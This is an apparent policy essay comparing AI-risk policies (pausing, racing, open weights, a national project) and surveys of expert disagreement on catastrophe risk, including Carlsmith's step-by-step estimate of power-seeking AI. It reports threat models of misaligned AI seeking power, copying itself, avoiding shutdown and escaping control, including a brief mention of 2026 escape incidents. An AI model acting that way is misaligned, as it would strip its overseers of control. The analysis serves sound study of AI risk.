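The main argument for a slowdown is that safety research needs time to catch up. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who turned to AI safety after winning a Fields Medal, is setting up an institute for mathematical research on it, but he accepts that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term, according to Gowers (2026) in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*.

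The extra time from a pause helps only if what researchers learn still applies to the stronger models that come later. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, the next models could also arrive in one large jump. Either problem would make a pause less useful, but a pause would probably make misaligned AI more likely only if it handed the lead to a more careless developer.

The effect on misuse by individuals is harder to judge. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, signed the July statement and warned that at the current pace, new models every couple of weeks would significantly increase the consequences of misuse. Slower progress would give both attackers and defenders fewer new tools. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly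 or use maliciously. Which side slower progress helps more may depend on the type of attack, since a software company can patch millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

The strongest argument against slowing down is the risk from hostile states. Amodei warned that if the United States greatly restrained its AI and China broke its promise to do the same, China could achieve geopolitical dominance. He wants any agreement to be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive. If the US slows down alone, its lead shrinks by every month of progress it gives up. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown need not eliminate America's lead, and he would keep export controls against China. But the lead might be shorter than the extra year or two he wants.

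The risks would be different under a treaty that also bound China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four strategies and rates the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under a global halt. These ratings assume that governments agree to a halt and can enforce it, which the paper acknowledges would be difficult. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Someone could therefore sensibly expect a pause by one country to raise the risk of catastrophe and a pause by all countries to lower it.

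Critics also worry about the power a slowdown would give to the companies that manage it. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026), a software developer, objects that a few American corporations would decide who can do what with AI, and when. Ronacher adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggests, has strong ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a limit on automated AI research could also prevent one company from getting so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei himself called AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

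### Racing ahead of a rival state

Trump argues for racing on the grounds that the winner will dominate. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A long American lead would make it harder for a hostile state to use AI to coerce others.

But a rival government that expects to lose the race might sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before the gap widens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high both when states restrain one another by threatening sabotage and when a US national project sets off an arms race. Racing might therefore make a hostile state less likely to win but war more likely. An expert asked about "the risk from hostile states" could say that racing lowers it or raises it, depending on whether they thought of the rival winning or of war.

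Racing probably increases the risk from misaligned AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that competitive pressure can worsen misalignment by encouraging companies to deploy systems too early. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the July statement that the world is in "a deadly race" that no one is willing to leave on their own.

The best reply is that a leading company has room to be careful and can influence others. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Sacks argues that companies have a more selfish reason for caution, because they could face enormous liability if their product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability is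 a good incentive to prevent cyberattacks of ordinary size, but a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Amodei also expects a commercial race to the bottom to increase the risk of misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Concern about misuse has led even a US administration committed to winning the AI race to hold back leading American models. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the US has no safety law specific to AI.

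Racing can raise or lower the risk that a small group seizes power, depending on which group one fears. The race gives American companies and agencies more powerful systems and a reason to avoid scrutiny. But if the United States lost, an autocracy could grow stronger, and Amodei has said that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him.

### Releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it, and the developer can't take the copy back. Some companies publish their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights secret.

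Ronacher wishes governments had forced companies to open their models. He argues that openness brings "built-in pacing", because if everyone had access on similar terms, a few companies could no longer run subsidised systems at a scale where they lose track of what their agents are doing. Openness would also spread power more widely. He is glad that Chinese laboratories copy the abilities of American models and publish the results, since this helps Europeans in particular.

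He points out that the models causing trouble now are all closed American ones. That is weak evidence about the effects of openness, because the companies with the most capable agents also keep them closed. Amodei wrote in his November essay that whether humanity loses control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Nobody can hold back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so publishing weights could make loss of control more likely. But it also lets independent researchers search for signs of misalignment, so it could raise or lower the risk overall.

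Open release increases the risk of misuse more directly, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but someone with the weights can train that refusal out. Open release would also give a rival state the model for free, which by Amodei's reasoning is a serious drawback. Ronacher doesn't worry about America losing to China. If Chinese companies are already publishing capable models, an American release adds less to what China has.

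Openness most clearly reduces the risk that a small group gains control through exclusive access to AI. But running a large model millions of times requires many chips, so whoever owns the data centres would keep much of their advantage.

### Why restricting access could weaken resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument for wide access. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did. They compare two strategies for making it safe, nonproliferation and resilience, and argue that the first undermines the second. Nonproliferation limits who can have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or a ban on open weights. Resilience prepares society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

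Building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, and knowledge of how to do it is widespread, so a restriction has to become more and more intrusive to keep working. In the meantime, society relies on a few models, so a flaw in one of them affects many users at once. Fewer people can study the technology or build defences with it, and the companies and agencies that still have access become more powerful. When someone eventually gets past the restriction, society will have had little practice in defending itself.

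Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud, but email providers can filter fraudulent messages and browsers can block dangerous links. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders have long used the same automated tools to find flaws in software. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that these tools have helped defenders more, since developers can scan their own programs and fix flaws before release.

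This argument has the same structure as the disagreement between A and B. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology. Someone who expects such a superintelligence would believe that open release would make matters much worse, because the mistake would be irreversible.

Resilience is hardest to achieve against biological weapons, because an attacker has to succeed only once and better air filters, vaccines and stockpiles take years to put in place. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about which strategy works in the long run, an open release before those defences exist could be dangerous. Defenders also don't always need the weights. A developer can give early access to the people who maintain important software or run hospitals, which improves their defences without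 giving every attacker a copy. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, which again raises the concern about concentrated power.

### One government-backed project

Instead of leaving development to competing companies, the US government could bring it together in a single project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates this strategy alongside what its authors call a light-touch approach, which leaves companies largely free and is close to current policy. Their category of "bad lock-in" covers harmful arrangements of power that become permanent, so it is the closest match to a small group seizing power:

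| Risk | Light-touch approach | US national project | Global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High | Low |
| Misuse | High | Low | Low |
| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Bad lock-in | Medium | High | Medium |

A national project would reduce misuse because fewer people could obtain the technology, but it would increase the risk of war by starting an arms race and the risk of lock-in by concentrating power. Two people could agree with every one of these ratings, and have the same headline estimate, and still have good reason to disagree about the project. Someone worried mainly about terrorists would have reason to support it, while someone worried mainly about a coup would have reason to oppose it.

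The rating for loss of control is more debatable. The paper acknowledges that one project could apply safeguards centrally. With no American competitor to beat, it could also slow down when a system began to look dangerous, though whether it did would depend on how close the rival state was. Supporters could also challenge the rating for lock-in, since courts and an elected legislature can supervise a government project more directly than a private company. But this would offer little protection if the people in charge used the project to escape that supervision.

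All these ratings are the authors' judgements. They describe the light-touch approach and the national project as "reckless and dangerous", so it is unsurprising that they rate the global halt best. But even they think a national project would greatly reduce misuse, so their ratings still show a conflict between risks.

The next table brings the policies together. "Lowers" and "raises" are relative to the current light-touch approach, and the names show whose judgement or argument supports each entry:

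| Policy | Misaligned AI | Misuse by individuals | Hostile states | Small group seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US slows down alone | Lowers (Amodei) | Disputed (Carroll; Amodei) | Raises (Trump; Amodei) | Disputed (Ronacher; Axios) |
| All countries halt | Lowers (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Lowers (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Lowers, judged by risk of war (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | No change (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) |
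| US races ahead | Raises (*The AI Risk Spectrum*) | Raises (Amodei) | Disputed (Trump; *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Disputed (Axios) |
| Companies release weights | Disputed (Ronacher; Amodei) | Disputed (Narayanan and Kapoor; Amodei) | Disputed (Ronacher; Amodei) | Lowers (Ronacher; Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| One US government project | Disputed (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Lowers (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Raises, judged by risk of war (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Raises (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) |

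Eight of the 20 entries are disputed. Real experts disagree about what the policies do, so they could recommend opposite policies even if they agreed on the size of every risk. A and B, by contrast, disagreed mainly about the size of each risk.

### Similar numbers, different recommendations

Amodei and Yoshua Bengio gave similar headline estimates in 2023, and both have since recommended policies. So has Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure of 10% is at the bottom of Amodei's range:

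| Person | Estimate | Event | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Slow down, but do not stop or pause (November 2026) |
| Bengio | 20% (2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Prohibit superintelligence for now (October 2025) |
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" (September 2026) | AI kills everyone within a decade | Prohibit superintelligence for now (October 2025) |

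Bengio and Hinton both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Amodei wrote a year later that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

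The three estimates differ more than they appear to. Amodei's description could include a disaster that most people survive, and neither he nor Bengio gave a deadline. Hinton's 10% is for the death of everyone within ten years, a much bleaker estimate than a 10% chance of any civilisation-scale disaster at any time. Amodei's and Bengio's estimates are also two or three years older than their recommendations, and Amodei no longer treats the risk as a fixed probability. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because developers and governments can change the odds.

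Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping. The first is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This fits the example of A and B, since he fears that a pause would increase a different risk. The second is that AI will bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases. Two people could agree on the probability of catastrophe under every policy and still disagree about a pause because one of them cared more about those cures. The third is his belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. But it is still a belief about how well safety measures work, and a headline estimate doesn't reveal it. So people with similar estimates who recommend different policies aren't necessarily worried about different causes.

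People who dismiss the risk disagree with one another too. Ronacher doesn't expect AI to cause extinction even if nobody slows down, and Trump says the robots won't take over. In a survey, both would probably give estimates near zero. Yet Ronacher welcomes Chinese laboratories catching up with American companies, while Trump wants the American companies to stay ahead. Ronacher's main concern is what AI will do to ordinary people, which an estimate of catastrophe would leave out even if the survey split it by cause.

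### Measures that help against most causes

Some measures reduce several risks at once, and people who disagree about how fast AI should advance have agreed on a few of them. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed AI risks as overblown two weeks earlier. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

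The agreement is weak evidence of real consensus, since Trump described it as only "morally binding" and a promise is easier to sign than a law. But the measures seem to involve fewer conflicts than a pause or a race.

Security around a model's weights makes them harder for criminals and foreign spies to steal, and makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to other computers. But strict secrecy could also help a small group that already controls the company hide what it is doing. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could reduce that danger. They could check a model for misalignment, test whether its safeguards against weapons research work, and notice if executives were secretly training it to obey only them.

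Reporting incidents can help even between rivals. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for this purpose. If an AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick explanation could help contain the attack and make the other government less likely to treat an accident as an act of war.

Of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation, three would help against several causes without serious conflict: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier, raise the argument about China again. This list is only a rough guide to the whole agenda, because it is one person's and omits open weights and a national project, but it suggests that a government could do a good deal before it had to decide which risk was largest.

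Alignment research is meant to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, but it can make misuse easier, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods that avoid this problem are possible in principle, and they recommend combining alignment with good governance and methods for keeping AI systems under control.

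Testing also becomes controversial when a model fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. If officials used that power, they would pause at least one company and would again have to ask how close its foreign rivals were. The tests would still provide information if officials never used it, but they might not keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so a government that expects to race could accept the evaluators and still reject that use of them.

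## What surveys show about experts who disagree

Amodei, Bengio and Ronacher have publicly explained the reasons for their recommendations. Most members of an expert panel haven't, so it takes data to find out whether a real panel resembles the invented panel AB, whose average hid two opposite recommendations.

Experts can disagree about how large the risk is, with one answering 0.1% and another 25%. They can also give similar answers but fear different causes, as A and B did. Researchers have documented disagreement over size very well but have hardly measured disagreement over causes among people with similar estimates, although several studies contain some evidence of it.

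### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The most thorough study of why estimates differ is the 22-person project that Karger described in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

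The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. That is a far stricter threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
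| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans at cognitive work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics also did little to persuade the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

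The groups also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon after that it would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that large mammals on most continents often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this trust may come from the position they were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with the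 past needs a theory of why it will happen.

One of the best questions the organisers found for bringing the two sides closer by 2030 was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. The median gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would reduce it by only 1.2 points on average, to about 21.5.

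There is a mathematical reason why such questions do so little to narrow disagreement. An answer can narrow the gap between two people on average only if they disagree beforehand about how likely that answer is. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 20% chance that the evaluator will find these abilities. If it does, they move to 45% and 3%, a gap of 42 points. If it doesn't, they move to 20% and 0.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is 24 points, the same as before. The institute makes the related point that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

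All of this is about the size of the risk, and the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed about it. The study therefore can't show how often people with the same estimate fear different causes. But the institute notes that members of each group disagree about which dangers are most likely. It leaves future researchers to identify these schools of thought and see whether they affect people's forecasts.

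The questions that mattered most to each group are also evidence of which causes of catastrophe they fear, though only indirect evidence, because the event that would change someone's mind need not be the one they fear most. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were more often about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. A government that wanted to reassure both groups would have to monitor different things for each.

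### Similar numbers on different timescales

The study also gives a real example of similar estimates hiding a difference that matters for policy. For the wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being, the groups' median probabilities over the next 1,000 years were 30% and 40%. A minister who saw only those medians would miss that the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

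A five-year pause could make a big difference if AI will displace humans in about 2045. Someone who expects this in 2450 has much less reason to want a pause now, and might prefer to build institutions that can last for centuries. Averaging hides this disagreement about timing just as it hid A and B's disagreement about causes. Whether the disagreement is visible depends on the question's deadline, since the groups seem far apart when it is 2100 but close when it is 3023.

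Experts with very different estimates can also support the same policy. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both are far too high. Other sceptics said they regarded a 1% risk as high. These comments come from a few people and don't specify a policy. But if many experts reason this way, their disagreement about probabilities may affect their advice less than their disagreement about causes.

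### AI as a tool or an agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is the survey that comes closest to asking what kind of danger experts have in mind. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and fewer than a tenth from AI safety researchers. Despite its title, the survey doesn't report numerical estimates of P(doom). Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also chose when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

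The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

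These views correlated with preferences about the pace of AI development. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. People in the tool cluster generally preferred faster development.

Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a short passage on AI, in some cases by a well-known advocate of caution, and their views barely changed. This is weak evidence against unfamiliarity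 being the main cause, since they read for only a few minutes.

If beliefs about AI come in two packages, averages may hide less than the example of A and B suggests. An expert's probability estimate would be a fair guide to which package they held, and so to what they thought the government should do. Experts with similar estimates would also mostly agree on what would cause a catastrophe.

But Field's survey could not have identified anyone like B, because none of its nine statements mentions terrorists, hostile states or a small group seizing power. B could agree that AI will remain a tool without goals and still think catastrophe is likely because people will use it as a weapon. The clusters depend on which statements respondents rate, so a survey with several statements about misuse might have produced a third cluster.

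Field also invited respondents to write in their own words, and the other causes appear in those comments. One respondent named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing current risk. Another worried about slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A third complained that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. The third would presumably oppose a slowdown that the second might welcome. Without a probability from each of them, we can't tell whether they would have given the same headline estimate.

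The ratings also suggest that views of the risk don't translate simply into views about what to do. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. They evidently thought the danger was smaller than people claim but still large enough to work on.

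Field has since interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement and describes the results in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026). Interviews can reveal reasoning that a five-point scale misses, but 25 people are too few to estimate how common a particular combination of beliefs is.

### Majorities for slowing down

More recent surveys have asked about policy directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The result suggests that concern about the pace of AI development has spread well beyond safety campaigners.

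The reported majority combines two answers that lead to different laws. Amodei, Bengio and Hinton could all have counted towards it, although only Bengio and Hinton want a prohibition. The result also doesn't link these policy views to respondents' estimates of the risk or to the causes they fear. A researcher might want slower progress because of misaligned systems, cyberattacks or job losses.

In the summer of 2024, University College London researchers surveyed 4,260 people who work on AI. Four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Yet Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not concerned. If so, many of those opposed had reasons that had little to do with extinction, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe would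 have been a poor guide to the policies they favored.

Respondents also named the one thing that worried them most. A test for hidden conflict needs each person's main worry, view on policy and probability of catastrophe. The survey provides the first two but no probabilities, because its questions were about attitudes.

Grace and colleagues asked a wider range of questions in their 2023 survey, including the probability of extinction or disempowerment, how much concern various scenarios deserved, and whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Respondents disagreed about the pace. Not everyone received the same questions, so only some respondents could have answered all the ones needed to compare estimates, causes and policy views.

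Experts on AI policy also have other fears. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* lists among its respondents' top concerns labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, by which they meant AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Someone who fears this might share Ronacher's objection to a slowdown that the companies manage.

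### High estimates and what to do about them

Two surveys from 2026 link risk estimates more closely to priorities. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended an event in the field and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Even so, they leaned slightly against giving more resources to preventing misaligned AI from taking over.

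A high estimate need not imply support for alignment work. Respondents may have thought that the field already spends enough on takeover, or that further money would do more good elsewhere. Both are beliefs about *r*, the share of the risk that a policy would remove in the earlier formula. A commenter on the survey offers another explanation for the result, that the question was confusing and some people may have voted for more of everything. The commenter also guesses that those invited represent only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

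A high estimate can also hide disagreement about whether a catastrophe is preventable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that some people think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, while others think it can but won't. Both groups might say 50%, but the first would see little use in a treaty, while the second would have strong reason to campaign for one.

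The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the views of 111 national security specialists, who answered a question that ties risk to policy more explicitly. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, supported the work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% felt that the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before the 2026 incidents in which frontier models escaped control. The report's lead author thinks those incidents would have influenced the results.

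The 61% who appear to favor easing off may include people who favor racing. Comparing a risk with a threshold treats the risk as something the country accepts in exchange for leadership, but some people believe that leadership lowers the risk. B, who estimates 20%, might set the threshold at 10% and so belong to the 61%, yet still recommend a race because B thinks it would cut the risk to 9%. The answer would count as evidence against racing only if it came with the respondent's estimate of how racing would change the risk.

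Other researchers have asked about many risks separately. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that the university conducted with MIT FutureTech, a research group. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT Sloan explains that the experts assessed each risk under two scenarios, and mentions misuse, misalignment and the centralisation of power as routes to mass harm. The survey shows which dangers the group as a whole takes seriously. To find policy disagreements that the group's answers hide, readers would also need to know whether the experts most afraid of misuse recommend different policies from those most afraid of misalignment.

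### The missing cross-tabulation

None of these surveys has published a cross-tabulation of each expert's headline estimate, main cause and preferred policy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes something similar as future work: asking AI experts in the United States and China what they believe the risks are and which methods of addressing each one are most promising. According to the paper, the survey would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but it might also uncover unexpected agreement, including between experts in the two countries.

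Separate totals for each question can't replace such a survey. Imagine 100 experts whose headline estimates are all between 5% and 20%. Half of them mainly fear misaligned AI and half mainly fear hostile use. The table shows two invented patterns for the policies they prefer:

| Main cause feared | Pattern 1: pause / race / hedge | Pattern 2: pause / race / hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI (50 experts) | 70% / 10% / 20% | 45% / 35% / 20% |
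| Hostile use (50 experts) | 20% / 60% / 20% | 45% / 35% / 20% |
| All 100 experts | 45% / 35% / 20% | 45% / 35% / 20% |

In pattern 1, experts with similar estimates recommend opposite policies because they fear different causes. In pattern 2, the cause they fear makes no difference to what they recommend, so the disagreement must have another source, perhaps what they think a pause would achieve or how much they value the benefits of AI. Both patterns have the same bottom row, the same estimates and the same number of people who fear each cause, so a survey that publishes only those totals fits either pattern equally well.

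Pattern 2 is a serious possibility, since people often support the same policy for different reasons. *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatories, and the concerns in their published comments range from AI agents exploiting software flaws to society being unprepared for such rapid progress. These concerns are compatible, and all the signatories can want the same tools for slowing down.

The survey would have to define the catastrophe, the deadline and the policies the same way for everyone, and separate a pause by one country from a pause by all of them. Experts with similar estimates would then go into the same band, which should be fairly wide because each expert's answer is itself uncertain. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's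 own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

The test does not need many experts. Suppose 60% of those who fear misaligned AI favour a pause, but only 30% of those who fear hostile use do. A survey would need about 40 people from each group within one band to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The panel has 339 members, so it would be large enough if about a quarter of them gave similar headline estimates and were evenly divided over the main cause.

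## Asking for the risk by cause

A survey could test for hidden disagreement by asking each expert to name a main cause of catastrophe and to estimate how much of their probability each cause accounts for. To make these estimates, the expert could divide their overall estimate among several causes, or take a single cause, list the steps that would have to happen before it led to catastrophe, and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

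### Shares that add up

If the minister had asked the invented experts A and B for these shares, the three panels that all reported 20% would have looked different from one another. Panel AA's mean shares would have been 18 points for misaligned AI and 2 for hostile use, AB's would have been 10 and 10, and BB's would have been 2 and 18.

Some published estimates divide the risk by cause but are less useful than they could be because they treat AI as a single cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites two. In March 2026, Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points from AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI.

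The shares of risk assigned to each cause no longer add up to the total when a catastrophe has several causes, as real ones may. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with a gradual process in which AI weakens economies and political institutions until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. If that event were a terrorist attack planned with AI, an expert could reasonably attribute the collapse to the attack or to the earlier damage.

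Counting a catastrophe once for each of its causes would make the total too high. Suppose an expert puts 12% on catastrophes that involve misaligned AI and 10% on catastrophes that involve hostile use, and 4 points of each figure come from catastrophes that involve both. The total is 18%, not the 22% that adding the figures gives. If the shared catastrophes need both causes, eliminating misalignment would remove 12 points and eliminating hostile use would remove 10, but eliminating both would remove only 18.

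A decision tree can prevent double counting by assigning each harm to a single category. *TASRA* (2023) uses one to sort society-wide harms from AI into six types. One type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and the other five differ in what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. Each type's share of the risk depends partly on the order of the questions, because a harm with mixed causes goes into the first type it fits.

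### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems would escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focused on what he called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

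Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith didn't assess remedies, so the last column gives only examples of policies that would act on each step.

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far | Policy that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Limits on computing power or research |
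| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Support for specialised tools that do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Alignment research |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Testing before release, and liability |
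| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Emergency shutdown plans and international cooperation |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Probably none |

Carlsmith's reasons for doubting a step often suggest what a government could do about it. He gave step 2 a 20% chance of failing because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work people want from APS systems. He thought step 4 might fail because weaker systems would probably misbehave first and give people time to respond. At step 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so humanity could still recover from a disaster of that size.

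Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. A cut of 10 percentage points reduces the total more when it comes at a less likely step. Lowering step 3 from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the total risk, while lowering step 2 from 80% to 70% removes an eighth. But the chain doesn't show which of these cuts a government could achieve.

These numbers are out of date. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two steps look much closer to certain today, since companies compete to sell AI agents that make and carry out plans. If both were 100% and the rest stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%. A pause would then have to work by giving people more time to solve the problems in steps 3 to 5, since it could no longer prevent step 1.

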